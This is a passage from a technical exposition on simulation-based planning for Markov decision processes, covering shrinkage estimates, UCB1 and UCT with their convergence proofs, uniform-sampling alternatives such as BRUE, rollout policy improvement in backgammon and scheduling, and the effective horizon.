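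Shrinkage corrects the reported value, but it can change the ranking only when the standard errors differ. In the example with nine barely sampled actions, a prior with m = 0 and τ = 0.5 halves their estimates and reduces the well-sampled action's estimate by 4%. The planner then picks the best action 74% of the time instead of 22%.

This works only as well as the prior. Ben-Haim (2025), in *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse*, accepts that the method removes the curse but asks where the probability distributions for the true values and the errors come from. With many similar actions, the estimates can supply them. If the estimates scatter more widely than their standard errors explain, the excess is an estimate of τ. In 2007, Gelman and two co-authors tested a version of this, *hierarchical Bayes*, on decision trees with many branches. With two actions, as for the worn machine, there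 is only one difference from which to estimate the spread, so the prior has to come from elsewhere.

The owner might, for example, treat every breakdown rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After ten simulated runs without a breakdown, the expected rate is then 1/12, or 0.083, instead of zero. That is above the threshold of 0.071, so the owner services the machine, which is right if the true rate is 0.2. But if the true rate for worn machines is 0.01, running the machine is better. An owner using the raw average of ten simulated runs would choose to run it 90% of the time, while an owner with this prior would never do so, because even ten simulated runs without a breakdown leave the expected rate above the threshold.

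## Giving more samples to promising actions

Shrinkage helps with uneven numbers of draws, but a planner can also choose how many draws each action gets. Sparse sampling gives every action at a node the same width C. But the number of draws needed to tell two actions apart grows as 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between their values. An action 10 worse than the best therefore needs a hundredth of the draws that an equally noisy action 1 worse needs. A planner that gives both the same number either wastes draws on the bad action or takes too few of the close rival.

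Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, point out that a planner that can skip half of the actions at each of D steps cuts the work by a factor of 2^D, which is 1,024 for ten steps. But nobody knows in advance which half to skip, and an action that looks bad after three unlucky draws may be the best one.

### The bandit rule

Statisticians study this difficulty in the *multi-armed bandit*, a decision problem with a single state, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Always playing the machine with the best average so far risks missing a better one, and playing them all equally often wastes money on the bad ones. The gambler's *cumulative regret* is the total expected loss from not always playing the best machine. For a large class of payout distributions, no strategy can make this regret grow more slowly than the logarithm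 of the number of plays.

A 2002 rule called *UCB1* (for "upper confidence bound") comes within a constant factor of that limit. With payouts between 0 and 1, it gives each action the score

average payout so far + √(2 ln t / s)

where t is the total number of plays and s is the number of plays of that action. The gambler plays the action with the highest score. Suppose that after 100 plays action A has an average of 0.6 from 80 plays and action B an average of 0.4 from 20. Their scores are 0.94 and 1.08, so the gambler tries B again. The bonus for a neglected action grows slowly as the others accumulate plays, so the gambler never abandons an action for good, but an inferior action gets only a number of plays proportional to ln t.

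The size of the bonus comes from a Chernoff-type bound. If an action's payouts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its true mean exceeds its score with probability at most 1/t⁴.

### Three planners that sample unevenly

Chang, Fu and colleagues (2005), in *An adaptive sampling algorithm for solving Markov decision processes*, apply this rule inside a recursive tree. Each sampled state gets N simulator calls, which the planner assigns to actions one at a time by the bandit rule. After each call, the planner fully evaluates the state it reached, using N new calls there, before it chooses the next action. Successive values for an action are therefore independent draws from the same distribution, as UCB1 requires.

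The estimated value of a state is the average over all N calls, including those that went to inferior actions, so it is biased low, whereas the maximum in sparse sampling is biased high. This method's bias shrinks in proportion to (ln N)/N, which is 0.046 for N = 100 and 0.007 for N = 1,000. The worst-case running time is of order (kN)^H for k actions, so the tree still grows exponentially with the horizon. Uneven sampling improves each node's estimate but does not make the tree shallower. Chang and colleagues illustrated the method on simple inventory-control problems. For problems with no fixed end, they propose using it to re-plan at every step.

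A recursive method like this one gives no answer until it has finished most of the tree. *On-Line Search for Solving Markov Decision Processes via Heuristic Sampling* (Péret and Garcia, 2004) describes a search meant to give a good action whenever it has to stop. The search starts from a nearly optimal policy and tries to improve its choice in the current state by growing a randomly sampled tree from there, in phases that each go deeper than the last. The sailing problem associated with this work became a standard test. A boat crosses a grid to a goal under a changing wind and cannot sail straight into the wind. Each move costs between 1 and 8.6, depending on its direction relative to the wind.

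*UCT* ("UCB applied to trees"), which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006, also works by repeated simulation, but it uses the bandit rule at every node of the tree it builds. Each simulation has four phases:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current state, take the action with the highest score, draw the next state from the simulator, and continue in this way until reaching a state that is not yet in the tree.
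2. *Expansion.* Add that state to the tree.
3. *Simulation.* Estimate the reward from there on, for example by choosing random actions up to the horizon. The next two sections discuss ways to do this.
4. *Backpropagation.* For every action taken along the path through the tree, raise its count by one and include the total discounted reward that followed it in its average.

The score of action a in state s is

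Q̂(s, a) + 2C_p √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q̂ is the average reward so far, N(s) counts the visits to the state and N(s, a) counts the times the planner chose a there. With C_p = 1/√2 this is the UCB1 score. If the rewards of each of D steps lie between 0 and 1, their total can reach D, and the analysis multiplies the bonus by D. When time runs out, the planner takes the root action with the highest average.

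Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees in which two players alternate moves, each move has a hidden random value, and the sign of the sum decides the winner. The experiments used trees with 2 possible moves per turn and 20 turns, and trees with 8 possible moves per turn and 8 turns, with 200 trees of each kind and 200 runs per tree. Alpha-beta, the standard exact search for two-player games, skips branches that cannot affect the result. UCT found the right move after about as many simulations as alpha-beta needs, and that number grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves. Simulation with uniformly random moves levelled off at a substantial error rate.

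They also found UCT significantly more efficient than its closest competitors on the sailing problem. That test helped UCT considerably by giving it the true values of the states at the edge of the tree, perturbed by at most 10%. The game trees also favoured UCT because every move adds to the final sum, so a good first move raises the average result even when the later moves are random.

### Why the original proof fails

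Kocsis and Szepesvári stated that the bias of UCT's root estimate shrinks as (log n)/n after n simulations, and that the probability of choosing the wrong action falls to zero as a power of n. This is hard to prove because the distribution of an action's rewards changes during the search. The rewards depend on which actions the planner chooses deeper in the tree, and those choices change as it collects more samples.

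For example, servicing the worn machine with three steps left leads to a good machine with two steps left. Running the good machine is then worth 18.73 and servicing it again is worth 9, assuming the last choice is correct. Early simulations try these two actions about equally often, so the average reward for servicing the worn machine is 0.9 × 13.87 = 12.48. This equals the true value of running the worn machine, so running and servicing it look equally good. Once nine simulations in ten run the good machine, the average for servicing the worn one rises to 15.98, and it eventually approaches the true value of 16.86.

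Kocsis and Szepesvári knew about this drift and allowed for it. Their proof works up from the bottom of the tree, assuming that the averages at each level stay close to their means with the same exponentially small failure probabilities as independent draws. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, show that the step from one level to the next uses a lemma about conditionally independent variables, although the variables it is applied to are not conditionally independent. Other work had already shown that the exponential bound fails even for an ordinary bandit, since under UCB1 the chance of a large deviation in the regret falls only as a power of its size. A logarithmic bonus is sized for exponentially rare errors, so it may be too small above the lowest level.

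The repair is a larger bonus. With t visits to the node and s to the action, Shah and colleagues use a constant times

t^(1/4) / s^(1/2)

in place of √(ln t / s). They prove that the error of the root estimate is then at most a fraction of the error in the leaf values plus a term of order n^(−1/2). They also note that the Go program AlphaGo Zero had used a bonus of order t^(1/2)/s, which likewise grows as a power of t.

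The larger bonus is safer, but it sends more simulations to inferior actions. For example, if two actions have true averages that differ by 0.1 and their node is visited a million times, the larger bonus with a constant of 1 sends about 57,000 of those visits to the inferior action, whereas UCB1 sends about 2,500.

Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, describe the repaired proof as covering only deterministic transitions, which would exclude the machine. They extend it to random transitions with fixed probabilities. Their theorem concerns a single node. If, below that node, the probability that an average of n rewards differs from its limit by more than z/√n is at most β/z^ξ, then the average at the node itself satisfies a bound of the same form with a smaller exponent. Applying the theorem level by level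 extends the guarantee to the root.

With the t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) bonus, the power falls from ξ to ξ/4 − 1 at each level up the tree, and the theorem requires ξ to exceed 8 at every level. A tree with ten levels of decisions therefore needs a power of about 2.4 million at the bottom. Independent rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy a bound with that power only if β is so large that the bonus at the bottom is about 470 times t^(1/4)/s^(1/2). With that bonus, a node would still split its first million visits 48% to 52% between the worst possible action and the best. The theorem proves that the search converges, but its constants are not usable as settings.

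Cömer and colleagues also tested FrozenLake, a small grid in which the player slips at random. They measured the error for the best action in one square next to the goal, averaged over ten runs. The error and its spread both shrank with more simulations, but a result from one step away is only weak evidence about deep trees. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) extends the same bonus and n^(−1/2) rate to risk-averse planners, with a constant that grows exponentially with the degree of risk aversion.

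### A chain that defeats the bonus

A search that is guaranteed to converge in the limit can still take practically forever to do so. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives a simple example. The player faces up to D decisions in a row and can stop or continue at each one. Stopping at decision d gives a reward of 1 − d/D, and continuing every time gives a reward of 1. With D = 40, stopping at the first decision gives 0.975, stopping at the second gives 0.95, and so on down to 0 at the last. The best plan is to continue all 40 times, but until a simulation does so, continuing looks worse than stopping because each later stop gives a smaller reward.

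Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected a mistake in the original proof of the delay. They analyse the bonus √(√t/s), which is the repaired UCT's bonus, t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), with a constant of 1. Coquelin and Munos had proposed it as an improvement on the logarithmic bonus.

Among the simulations run before the first one reaches the end, let m_d be the number that continue at least d times, so that m_0 is the total. For a simulation to reach the end, continuing must score at least as high as stopping at every decision d. When the first simulation does so, the average for stopping is exactly 1 − d/D, and the average for continuing is at most 1 − (d + 1)/D, because no earlier simulation has collected the final 1. The bonus for continuing must therefore exceed the bonus for stopping by at least 1/D, which has two consequences.

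- The action with the larger bonus has had fewer visits, so at most half of the simulations that reached decision d continued: m_(d−1) ≥ 2m_d.
- The bonus for continuing is itself at least 1/D. Squaring √(√m_(d−1)/m_d) ≥ 1/D twice gives m_(d−1) ≥ (m_d/D²)².

Near the end of the chain the counts are small, and only the doubling matters. One earlier simulation must have reached the last decision, so m_39 is at least 1 and m_16 is at least 2^23. From there the squaring takes over. The 2007 proof had let it start at the bottom of the chain, where dividing by D² leaves numbers too small to grow. For D = 40:

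| Times continued | Simulations needed, at least |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 8.4 million |
| 15 | 27 million |
| 14 | 295 million |
| 13 | 3.4 × 10^10 |
| 12 | 4.5 × 10^14 |
| 11 | 8 × 10^22 |
| 0 (the total) | 2^65,536 |

The general bound is 2 raised to the power 2^⌊D − 2 − 4 log₂ D⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. At D = 40 the inner exponent is 16, which gives 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A complete binary tree of depth 40 has 2^40 leaves, about 10^12, all of which a computer can check.

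The logarithmic bonus of the original UCT does far worse. With that bonus, the second consequence becomes m_(d−1) ≥ exp(m_d/(2D²)). For D = 40, at least 262,144 simulations must have continued 21 times, so at least 10^35 must have continued 20 times, and the number that continued 19 times has more than 10^31 digits. Orseau and Munos extend the argument to the bonus in AlphaGo and its successors, assuming that the neural network guiding the search favours neither action.

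The repaired UCT provably converges at the rate n^(−1/2), but it can still need 2^65,536 simulations before it first reaches the best reward. This is consistent with the proof because the constant in front of n^(−1/2) depends on the problem and can be extremely large. The chain is an extreme case, though. Its rewards are deterministic, so, as Orseau and Munos note, the bound would not apply to a program that never revisits a finished branch. They suggest using an endless tree to rule out this exception.

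Coquelin and Munos also propose safer rules. One multiplies the bonus by a factor that grows about 2.4-fold with each remaining step. Another treats every leaf as a separate slot machine and gives each node the highest score among its leaves. Both have worst-case bounds roughly exponential in D, like exhaustive search. With the larger bonus, the planner samples almost uniformly near the root for an exponentially long time, even if one branch contains only zeros and the other only ones.

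### Traps in chess, territory in Go

UCT first became famous in Go, where a program using it was the first to play at master level on the small 9 × 9 board. In chess it has done much less well than *minimax* search, which examines every line of play to a fixed depth and assumes best play by both sides. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) attributes the difference to *search traps*. A player falls into a level-k trap by making a move that lets the opponent force a win in k moves.

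They looked for such traps in chess positions taken from 200 grandmaster games and from 200 games in which a third of the moves were random and a chess program chose the rest. After 47 half-moves, about 12% of the grandmaster positions and up to 15% of the others contained a trap of level 5 or lower for the player whose turn it was. Wins in Go depend on territory accumulated over the whole board, so when a game could last dozens more moves, a player can very rarely lose it in three.

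They then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needs to find the trap. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the move into the trap should get a value of about −1.

| Trap level | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT rates the losing move almost as highly as the best one. The comparison uses one board per level, so the exact numbers mean little, but a further experiment supports the same conclusion. It started the search inside the trap and gave UCT up to ten times the effort minimax needs. UCT proved the loss at level 3, but at level 5 its value estimate stayed above −0.15. At level 7 it found the win in some runs and missed it in others, spending about 95% of its simulations on lines deeper than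 the winning one.

The cause is similar to that in the chain example. The opponent's winning reply is one of many, and until the search concentrates on it, the average at that node comes mostly from games in which the opponent missed the win. Minimax immediately uses the value of the reply that is worst for the player. However, both kinds of search play well with little added help in the board game Mancala, which Ramanujan and Selman study in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*.

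UCT's successes are also weaker evidence for the bonus formula than they look. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman (2013) reviewed the systems that had made UCT popular and found that the truly successful ones all combined it with other ways of estimating a move's value. In the Go program MoGo, one such estimate was worth several thousand UCT simulations, and with it the best setting for the exploration bonus was zero.

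### Sampling to choose and sampling to earn

Domshlak and Feldman make the more basic objection that UCB1 solves the problem of a gambler who keeps the payouts. A planner collects no reward from its simulations, so only the quality of the action it finally takes matters. The relevant loss is the *simple regret*, the value lost by taking the recommended action once and acting optimally afterwards.

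The two aims require different allocations. Suppose the owner of the worn machine again knows the exact values of the next states, rescaled so that a breakdown counts as 0 and a survival as 1. Running then averages 0.8, and servicing always gives 0.929. In 100 simulations, UCB1 typically tries servicing about 65 times and running about 35 times, because servicing has the higher average. But one draw of servicing is enough to learn its value. The owner chooses wrongly 0.6% of the time with 50 draws each, but only 0.03% of the time with 99 draws of running and one of servicing.

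The difference grows with the number of simulations n. UCB1 draws an inferior action only about ln n times. The probability of misjudging an action falls exponentially with its number of draws, so with about ln n draws, the simple regret falls as n^(−c) for some constant c that depends on the problem. Uniform sampling gives every action a fixed share of n, so its simple regret falls as e^(−cn). Sébastien Bubeck, Rémi Munos and Gilles Stoltz proved these rates for bandits, but they found that UCB-style sampling does better when the number of draws is moderate, because it concentrates sooner on the few most promising actions.

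To achieve the faster rate in trees, Domshlak and Feldman's *BRUE* algorithm separates exploring from estimating. Each simulation chooses actions uniformly at random down to a certain depth, then takes the actions that currently look best. The reward collected after the switch updates only the node where the switch happened, so the random moves above it don't distort any estimate. Successive simulations cycle the switching depth through the whole horizon.

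UCT sometimes found a reasonable action sooner than BRUE on 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 sailing grids, but BRUE overtook it fairly quickly. A refined version of BRUE was better than UCT throughout. UCT did no better than *flat Monte Carlo*, which builds no tree and values each first move by random play alone. No method had problem-specific help in these tests. The refined version of BRUE also came first on all five problem types tested from the 2011 planning competition, with an average of five seconds per decision. UCT and flat Monte Carlo again scored about the same.

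Feldman and Domshlak (2014), in *On MABs and Separation of Concerns in Monte-Carlo Planning for MDPs*, prove an exponential rate for a related algorithm, *MaxBRUE*, which also samples uniformly. With k actions, at most B next states per action, horizon H, rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of ε between the two best actions at the root, the probability of a wrong choice after n simulations is at most

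3k(3Bk)^H × exp(−ε²n / (4k(4Bk)^H H²)).

A bound that shrinks exponentially can also be useless until n is large. For the worn machine with three steps left, k and B are both 2 and the gap is 0.11 after rescaling the rewards. The bound stays above 1, and so is uninformative, until n reaches about 230 million. That is still far better than the chain's guarantee for UCT, but this theorem is no more useful for estimating how many simulations a small problem needs.

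The same paper compares MaxBRUE, which samples uniformly, with two methods that sample by UCB1. On sailing grids of 20 × 20 and 40 × 40, averaged over 2,000 runs, uniform sampling did best at every time limit. On four tasks from each of the five competition problem types, the scores were mostly close. Uniform sampling tended to do better where the numbers of actions and outcomes stay small as the task grows, as in Navigation and Crossing Traffic. UCB1 did better in a traffic-control problem, where both numbers grow exponentially, and on the larger tasks of two intermediate types. In a tree with that many branches, uniform sampling gives each branch too few samples for a useful estimate.

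Another alternative to UCB1 for choosing is TrailBlazer, the algorithm of Grill and colleagues, which drops clearly inferior actions as it goes.

### Averaging or maximising

The planner also needs a way to combine the results below a node. UCT, like the algorithm of Chang and colleagues, averages all the rewards that passed through the node, including those from exploratory choices. A planner can instead use the Bellman equation, as sparse sampling does, and recompute the node's value from the largest current estimate among its actions. Thomas Keller and Malte Helmert made this change to UCT in 2013, and their version, *MaxUCT*, substantially outperformed the original in their experiments.

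In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Feldman and Domshlak tested whether maximising is better in general by comparing MaxBRUE, which maximises, with BRUE, which averages. Both explored uniformly, so only their updates differed. BRUE averages rewards from the actions that currently look best, which avoids much of the drift in UCT.

Their analysis centres on the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the maximum of several noisy estimates to be too high. Averaging cannot systematically overrate a bad action, because no simulated choices can beat the best policy, and so a simulation's expected reward never exceeds the true value of its first action. To keep one bad action from looking good, a maximising planner needs accurate estimates for all k actions in all B next states, and so on down the tree, a requirement of order (kB)^H over H steps. For averaging, the requirement can be as small as B^H. With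 20 actions, 20 next states and ten steps, the two requirements are about 10^26 and 10^13. The smaller figure is an informal best case that applies when successive simulations mostly pass through the same states.

The experiments used artificial problems with a horizon of ten steps and known action values, so the simple regret could be measured exactly.

| Problem | Better update |
| --- | --- |
| 20 actions, 20 equally likely next states | maximising, after a slower start |
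| 200 actions, 200 next states, or both | averaging |
| 20 of each, one next state with probability 0.9 | averaging |
| first rewards equal for all actions, equally likely next states | maximising, even with more actions and next states |

When early rewards don't help distinguish good actions from bad ones, the planner has to find the good actions deep in the tree first. Its averages by then include many rewards from wrong choices, which take a long time to outweigh. A maximum stops using the old choice as soon as another action's estimate is higher.

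The third kind of problem also exposed a weakness in relying on observed frequencies, which is unrelated to maximising. If the likely next state is worse than the unlikely ones, much of an action's value lies in outcomes that few simulations reach. BRUE performed well when it drew next states from the simulator. When it drew them from the frequencies observed so far, it did as badly as MaxBRUE, which also relies on those frequencies, because the rare good outcomes had often not yet appeared at deep nodes with few visits.

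## Simulating a fixed policy after the first move

Tree searches spend most of their simulations working out what to do after the first move. A cheaper method leaves all the later choices to a policy the planner already has, such as a rule of thumb or a fast program. With this *base policy* π, the planner chooses an action in state s as follows:

1. Take each available action once in the simulator.
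2. Let π make every later choice up to the horizon, and add up the discounted reward. One such simulated future is a *rollout*.
3. Do this n times for each action and average the totals.
4. Take the action with the highest average, and start again from the next real state.

The averages estimate Q^π(s, a), the value of taking a now and following π afterwards. The simulation takes no maximum, so it adds no upward bias, and running n simulations of H steps for each of k actions takes only knH simulator calls. But the estimates include the effects of any mistakes π makes in later steps. Flat Monte Carlo, from the previous section, is the case where π chooses actions at random, and UCT often uses rollouts below the tree it has built.

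Take the careless owner, who always runs the machine unless it is broken. That policy is worth 63.01 from a good machine and 49.32 from a worn one. Changing only the first move gives:

| State | Run now, then always run | Service now, then always run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| good | 63.01 | 56.71 |
| worn | 49.32 | 56.71 |

Choosing the larger number in each row means running a good machine and servicing a worn one, which is the best policy. One round of improvement is enough to find it, even though both estimates for the worn machine are too low. The true Q* values are 67.38 for running and 70.87 for servicing, and the estimates fall short by 18.1 and 14.2, because the base policy's later mistakes lose more reward when it starts with a worn machine.

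The owner has to estimate these numbers by simulation. From a worn machine, the total reward has a standard deviation of about 17 if the first move is to run and 14 if it is to service. With 34 rollouts per action, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3.7, half the gap of 7.40, and the owner chooses wrongly about 2% of the time. At 55 steps per rollout, this takes 3,740 simulator calls. The three-step sampled tree with ten draws per action took up to 8,420 calls and chose wrongly 17% of the time.

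A better base policy does not always make the choice easier. If the simulated owner follows the best policy after the first move, the totals vary less, but the gap shrinks to 3.49. The same reliability then takes about 61 rollouts per action.

### Why the new policy is at least as good

Call the resulting policy π′, and suppose for now that the planner knows Q^π exactly. In every state, π′ takes the action with the largest Q^π, so Q^π(s, π′(s)) is at least Q^π(s, π(s)), which equals V^π(s). Let z be the state where π′ falls furthest short of π, let D = V^π(z) − V^π′(z) be the shortfall there, and let b be the action that π′ takes at z. Then

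D ≤ Q^π(z, b) − V^π′(z) = γ Σ P(s′ | z, b) (V^π(s′) − V^π′(s′)) ≤ γD.

The immediate reward of b cancels in the middle step because both terms include it. Since γ < 1, D ≤ γD implies D ≤ 0, so π′ is at least as good as π from every state. If no action in any state is better than the one π chooses, V^π satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and π was already optimal.

Repeating the improvement with π′ as the new base is called *policy iteration*. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Line Policy Iteration with Trajectory-Driven Policy Generation*, give a short proof that, for a deterministic problem with N steps, it finds the best policy in at most N rounds. The last decision is optimal after one round, the last two after two, and so on back to the first.

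If every estimate can be off by up to e, the first inequality weakens by 2e. The shortfall then satisfies D ≤ 2e + γD, so D is at most 2e/(1 − γ). This is the loss bound from the first section, except that it compares π′ with the base policy instead of the best one. At γ = 0.9, errors of 1 could in principle make the new policy 20 worse than the old one. A planner can avoid this by switching from π's action only when another action's estimate is more than 2e higher. Every switch is then a true improvement, but the planner will miss some small improvements.

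The noise does little harm in the machine example. An owner who simulates 34 new rollouts per action at every step wrongly runs a worn machine about 2% of the time and wrongly services a good one about 3.5% of the time. Starting with a good machine, that owner earns about 76.4 in the long run, compared with 63.01 under the base policy and 78.74 under the best policy.

The average of the rollouts is much better for choosing a move than for estimating V*. In *Bootstrapping Simulation-Based Algorithms with a Suboptimal Policy*, Nguyen, Silander and colleagues bound the error of the estimate by the sum of the base policy's shortfall, the truncation error and the sampling noise. More and longer rollouts reduce the last two but not the shortfall, which is 15.7 for a good machine and the careless owner.

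### Backgammon

Backgammon players roll out a position by playing it to the end many times with different dice. Galperin (1994) described using rollouts on a parallel supercomputer to improve a program's decisions during play. In a 1996 conference paper, *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin tested the method on programs of very different strength, with the base program making the moves for both sides.

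A typical position has about 20 legal moves, and good ones often differ by only about 0.01 points in expected score. A game ends with a gain or loss of 1, 2 or 3 points, so the standard deviation is at least 1, and a standard error of 0.01 takes at least 10,000 rollouts per move. Tesauro and Galperin saved work by dropping moves that had become unlikely to be the best or were so close to the leader that the choice hardly mattered. A decision still took several tens of thousands of rollouts of 25 to 30 steps each, which required about a million decisions by the base program.

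They measured strength by the average score against TD-Gammon 2.1, a strong program of Tesauro's, which played without look-ahead, and by the average loss per move on about 800 test positions.

| Base program | Points per game, alone | With rollouts | Loss per move, alone | With rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| random moves | not measured | not measured | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| simple network | −0.52 | −0.01 | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
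| same network with added noise | −0.65 | −0.02 | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| simple network with extra inputs | −0.32 | +0.04 | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |

The scores with rollouts have a standard error of about 0.02, so the first two networks played about as well as TD-Gammon and the third was probably slightly better. These scores are stronger evidence than the theorem alone, which guarantees improvement against the simulated opponent. The simulated opponent here was the weak base program, while the real one was TD-Gammon. The losses per move are less independent evidence, because Tesauro and Galperin graded the test positions using rollouts by TD-Gammon itself. For slower, stronger networks they cut the rollouts short, a method covered in the next section.

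### Scheduling

Rollouts need no random sampling when the base policy's value has a formula. *Rollout Algorithms for Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (Bertsekas and Castanon, 1998 report; journal article 1999) studies a quiz in which a contestant chooses the order of the questions. Question i pays v_i, and the contestant answers it correctly with probability p_i. The first wrong answer ends the quiz, but the contestant keeps the money won so far.

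The greedy rule picks the question with the highest expected payment p_i v_i, without accounting for the risk of losing the later questions. Suppose question A pays 1 with probability 0.9 and question B pays 2 with probability 0.5. The greedy rule starts with B, which gives an expected total of 0.5 × (2 + 0.9) = 1.45, while starting with A gives 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 1.8. The best order in this basic quiz ranks questions by the index p_i v_i/(1 − p_i). If each question is available only at certain times, the index rule is no longer optimal, and an exact solution has to consider every subset of questions.

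The rollout method tries each available question next, lets the simple rule order the rest, and calculates the expected total. Bertsekas and Castanon tested quizzes with 20 questions and 20 time slots, where on average a contestant could attempt 10% of the questions in any slot. These were small enough to solve exactly. They drew the success probabilities at random between a minimum and 1, and averaged over 30 problems for each minimum. The results are percentages of the best possible reward:

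| Minimum success probability | Greedy rule | With rollouts | Index rule | With rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 41% | 75% | 43% | 77% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 82% | 53% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 61% | 88% | 66% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 76% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

Trying promising pairs of questions before switching to the rule raised the 75% to 81%, but made little or no difference when the success probabilities were higher. In this table, rollouts recover at least half of what the simple rule loses. They recovered less when chance also blocked 40% of the attempts, where the method estimated the base rule's value as if the quiz were shorter and had no blocking. At a minimum probability of 0.8, rollouts raised the greedy rule from 82% to 88%, recovering a third of its loss, and the index rule from 84% to 88%, recovering a quarter.

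In another test, 16 questions formed a network and the contestant could move only between connected ones. Rollouts reached about 95% of the best possible reward. With 100 questions, an exact solution was impractical to compute, but rollouts still took a fraction of a second on a 1990s workstation and beat both simple rules.

The improvement guarantee requires the base rule to be a policy. Some scheduling heuristics plan a whole sequence but would plan a different ending if restarted halfway. The value calculated at the first step is then based on later choices that the heuristic will not make, and the rollout method can end up worse than the original plan. Bertsekas and Castanon call a heuristic *sequentially consistent* if restarting it partway through its plan always produces the rest of the same plan, as happens with rules that rank the questions. Li and colleagues need a similar condition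 when they train a new policy on each improved plan. In their example, one round cuts the cost from 20 to 15, but a trained policy that departs from the new plan halfway does not keep the gain.

### A step of Newton's method

The theorem does not explain why a single round often helps so much. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a round is a step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solving the resulting linear equation.

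The maximum is what bends the Bellman equation. For the worn machine, it reads

V(worn) = max(9 + 0.72 V(worn) + 0.18 V(broken), 0.9 V(good)).

The weights 0.72 and 0.18 are the discount factor times the probabilities that the machine survives and that it breaks. The second entry is larger at the careless owner's values, so a rollout planner keeps only that entry. This leaves three linear equations for the three states. Their solution, 78.74, 70.87 and 40.87, is the exact V*. One sweep of value iteration from the same starting point would only raise V(worn) from 49.32 to 56.71.

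A control problem shows the method's speed better, because the method does not reach the exact solution in a finite number of steps. Suppose a controller has to bring a deviation x to zero. At each step it changes x by an amount u and incurs a penalty of x² + u², without discounting. If a rule removes a fixed share of the deviation at each step, its total penalty is proportional to the square of the initial deviation.

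| Policy | Share removed per step | Total cost, as a multiple of x² | Excess over the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| base | 19.1% | 3.000 | 1.382 |
| after one round | 75.0% | 1.667 | 0.049 |
| after two rounds | 62.5% | 1.6182 | 0.00015 |
| best | 61.8% | 1.6180 | 0 |

Near the solution, the error after each round is proportional to the square of the error before it. Tesauro and Galperin suspected something similar in backgammon, where rollouts seemed to cut the loss by a larger factor for stronger base programs. The factors in the table above, from the weakest program to the strongest, are 2.5, 3.8, 3.2 and 3.9, which fit this pattern only loosely.

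The squaring is not very informative when the base policy is far from the best. Looking several steps ahead before the rollouts start can help in that case. Rawat explains that the extra steps are ordinary value iteration, each of which shrinks the error by a factor of γ, and that only the final choice of action is a Newton step.

### When random play is good enough

The weakest base policy in common use picks every action at random. If the machine's owner tosses a coin to choose between running and servicing it, the value is 43.74 in the good state and 39.10 in the worn state. Under this policy, servicing a worn machine first scores 39.37 and running it first scores 38.84. Servicing correctly ranks first, but the gap is only 0.53, so choosing correctly 98% of the time would take about 5,300 rollouts per action instead of 34.

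Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked how often the random policy's values put actions in the right order in problems used to test learning algorithms. They took 155 deterministic problems from video games and grid puzzles, some with tens of millions of states, and listed every state so they could calculate those values exactly. They also ran PPO, a standard learning algorithm, for up to five million steps on each problem.

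| | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| best action under random play is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| it is not | 15 | 36 |

Acting greedily on the random policy's values was optimal in 104 of the 155 problems, including 80 of the 95 that PPO solved. PPO did not solve the other 24, shown in the upper right, so values that rank the actions correctly are not enough if a planner cannot detect the ranking.

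Two problems, each with ten steps and two actions per step, show how much the number of rollouts needed can vary. In the first, only one of the 1,024 action sequences gives a reward. The right first move has the higher value under random play, but only one in 512 rollouts from it reaches the reward, so a planner needs about 355 of them for an even chance of seeing the reward once. In the second, each right move adds 1 to a reward given at the end. The right first move raises the average reward by 1, and the nine random moves that follow give a standard deviation of 1.5, so 18 rollouts per action identify the right first move about 98% of the time. In both problems, a look-ahead that stops before the end gives no information about which first move is better.

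The *effective horizon* combines both requirements. It comes from a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random rollouts, and fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average before moving on to the next step. If m_k is the smallest m that finds the best policy at least half the time, the effective horizon is

H_eff = the minimum over k of k + log_A(m_k),

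where A is the number of actions. With T steps in the problem, the algorithm then uses T² A^H_eff simulated steps. Looking one step further multiplies the number of sequences by A, but can greatly reduce the rollouts that each needs. On the machine, one step of value iteration on the random policy's values raises the gap in the worn state from 0.53 to 4.27. In the ten-step problem with a single reward, the effective horizon is close to the full ten steps, while in the other it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

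Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the video game Freeway, which has three actions. That corresponds to about 180 million simulated steps. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the estimate is high, but it is much closer than the roughly 10^25 given by a worst-case bound that ignores the problem's structure. Across the 155 problems, the formula's rank correlation with the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the best older bound. In 86% of the problems, the formula also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed.

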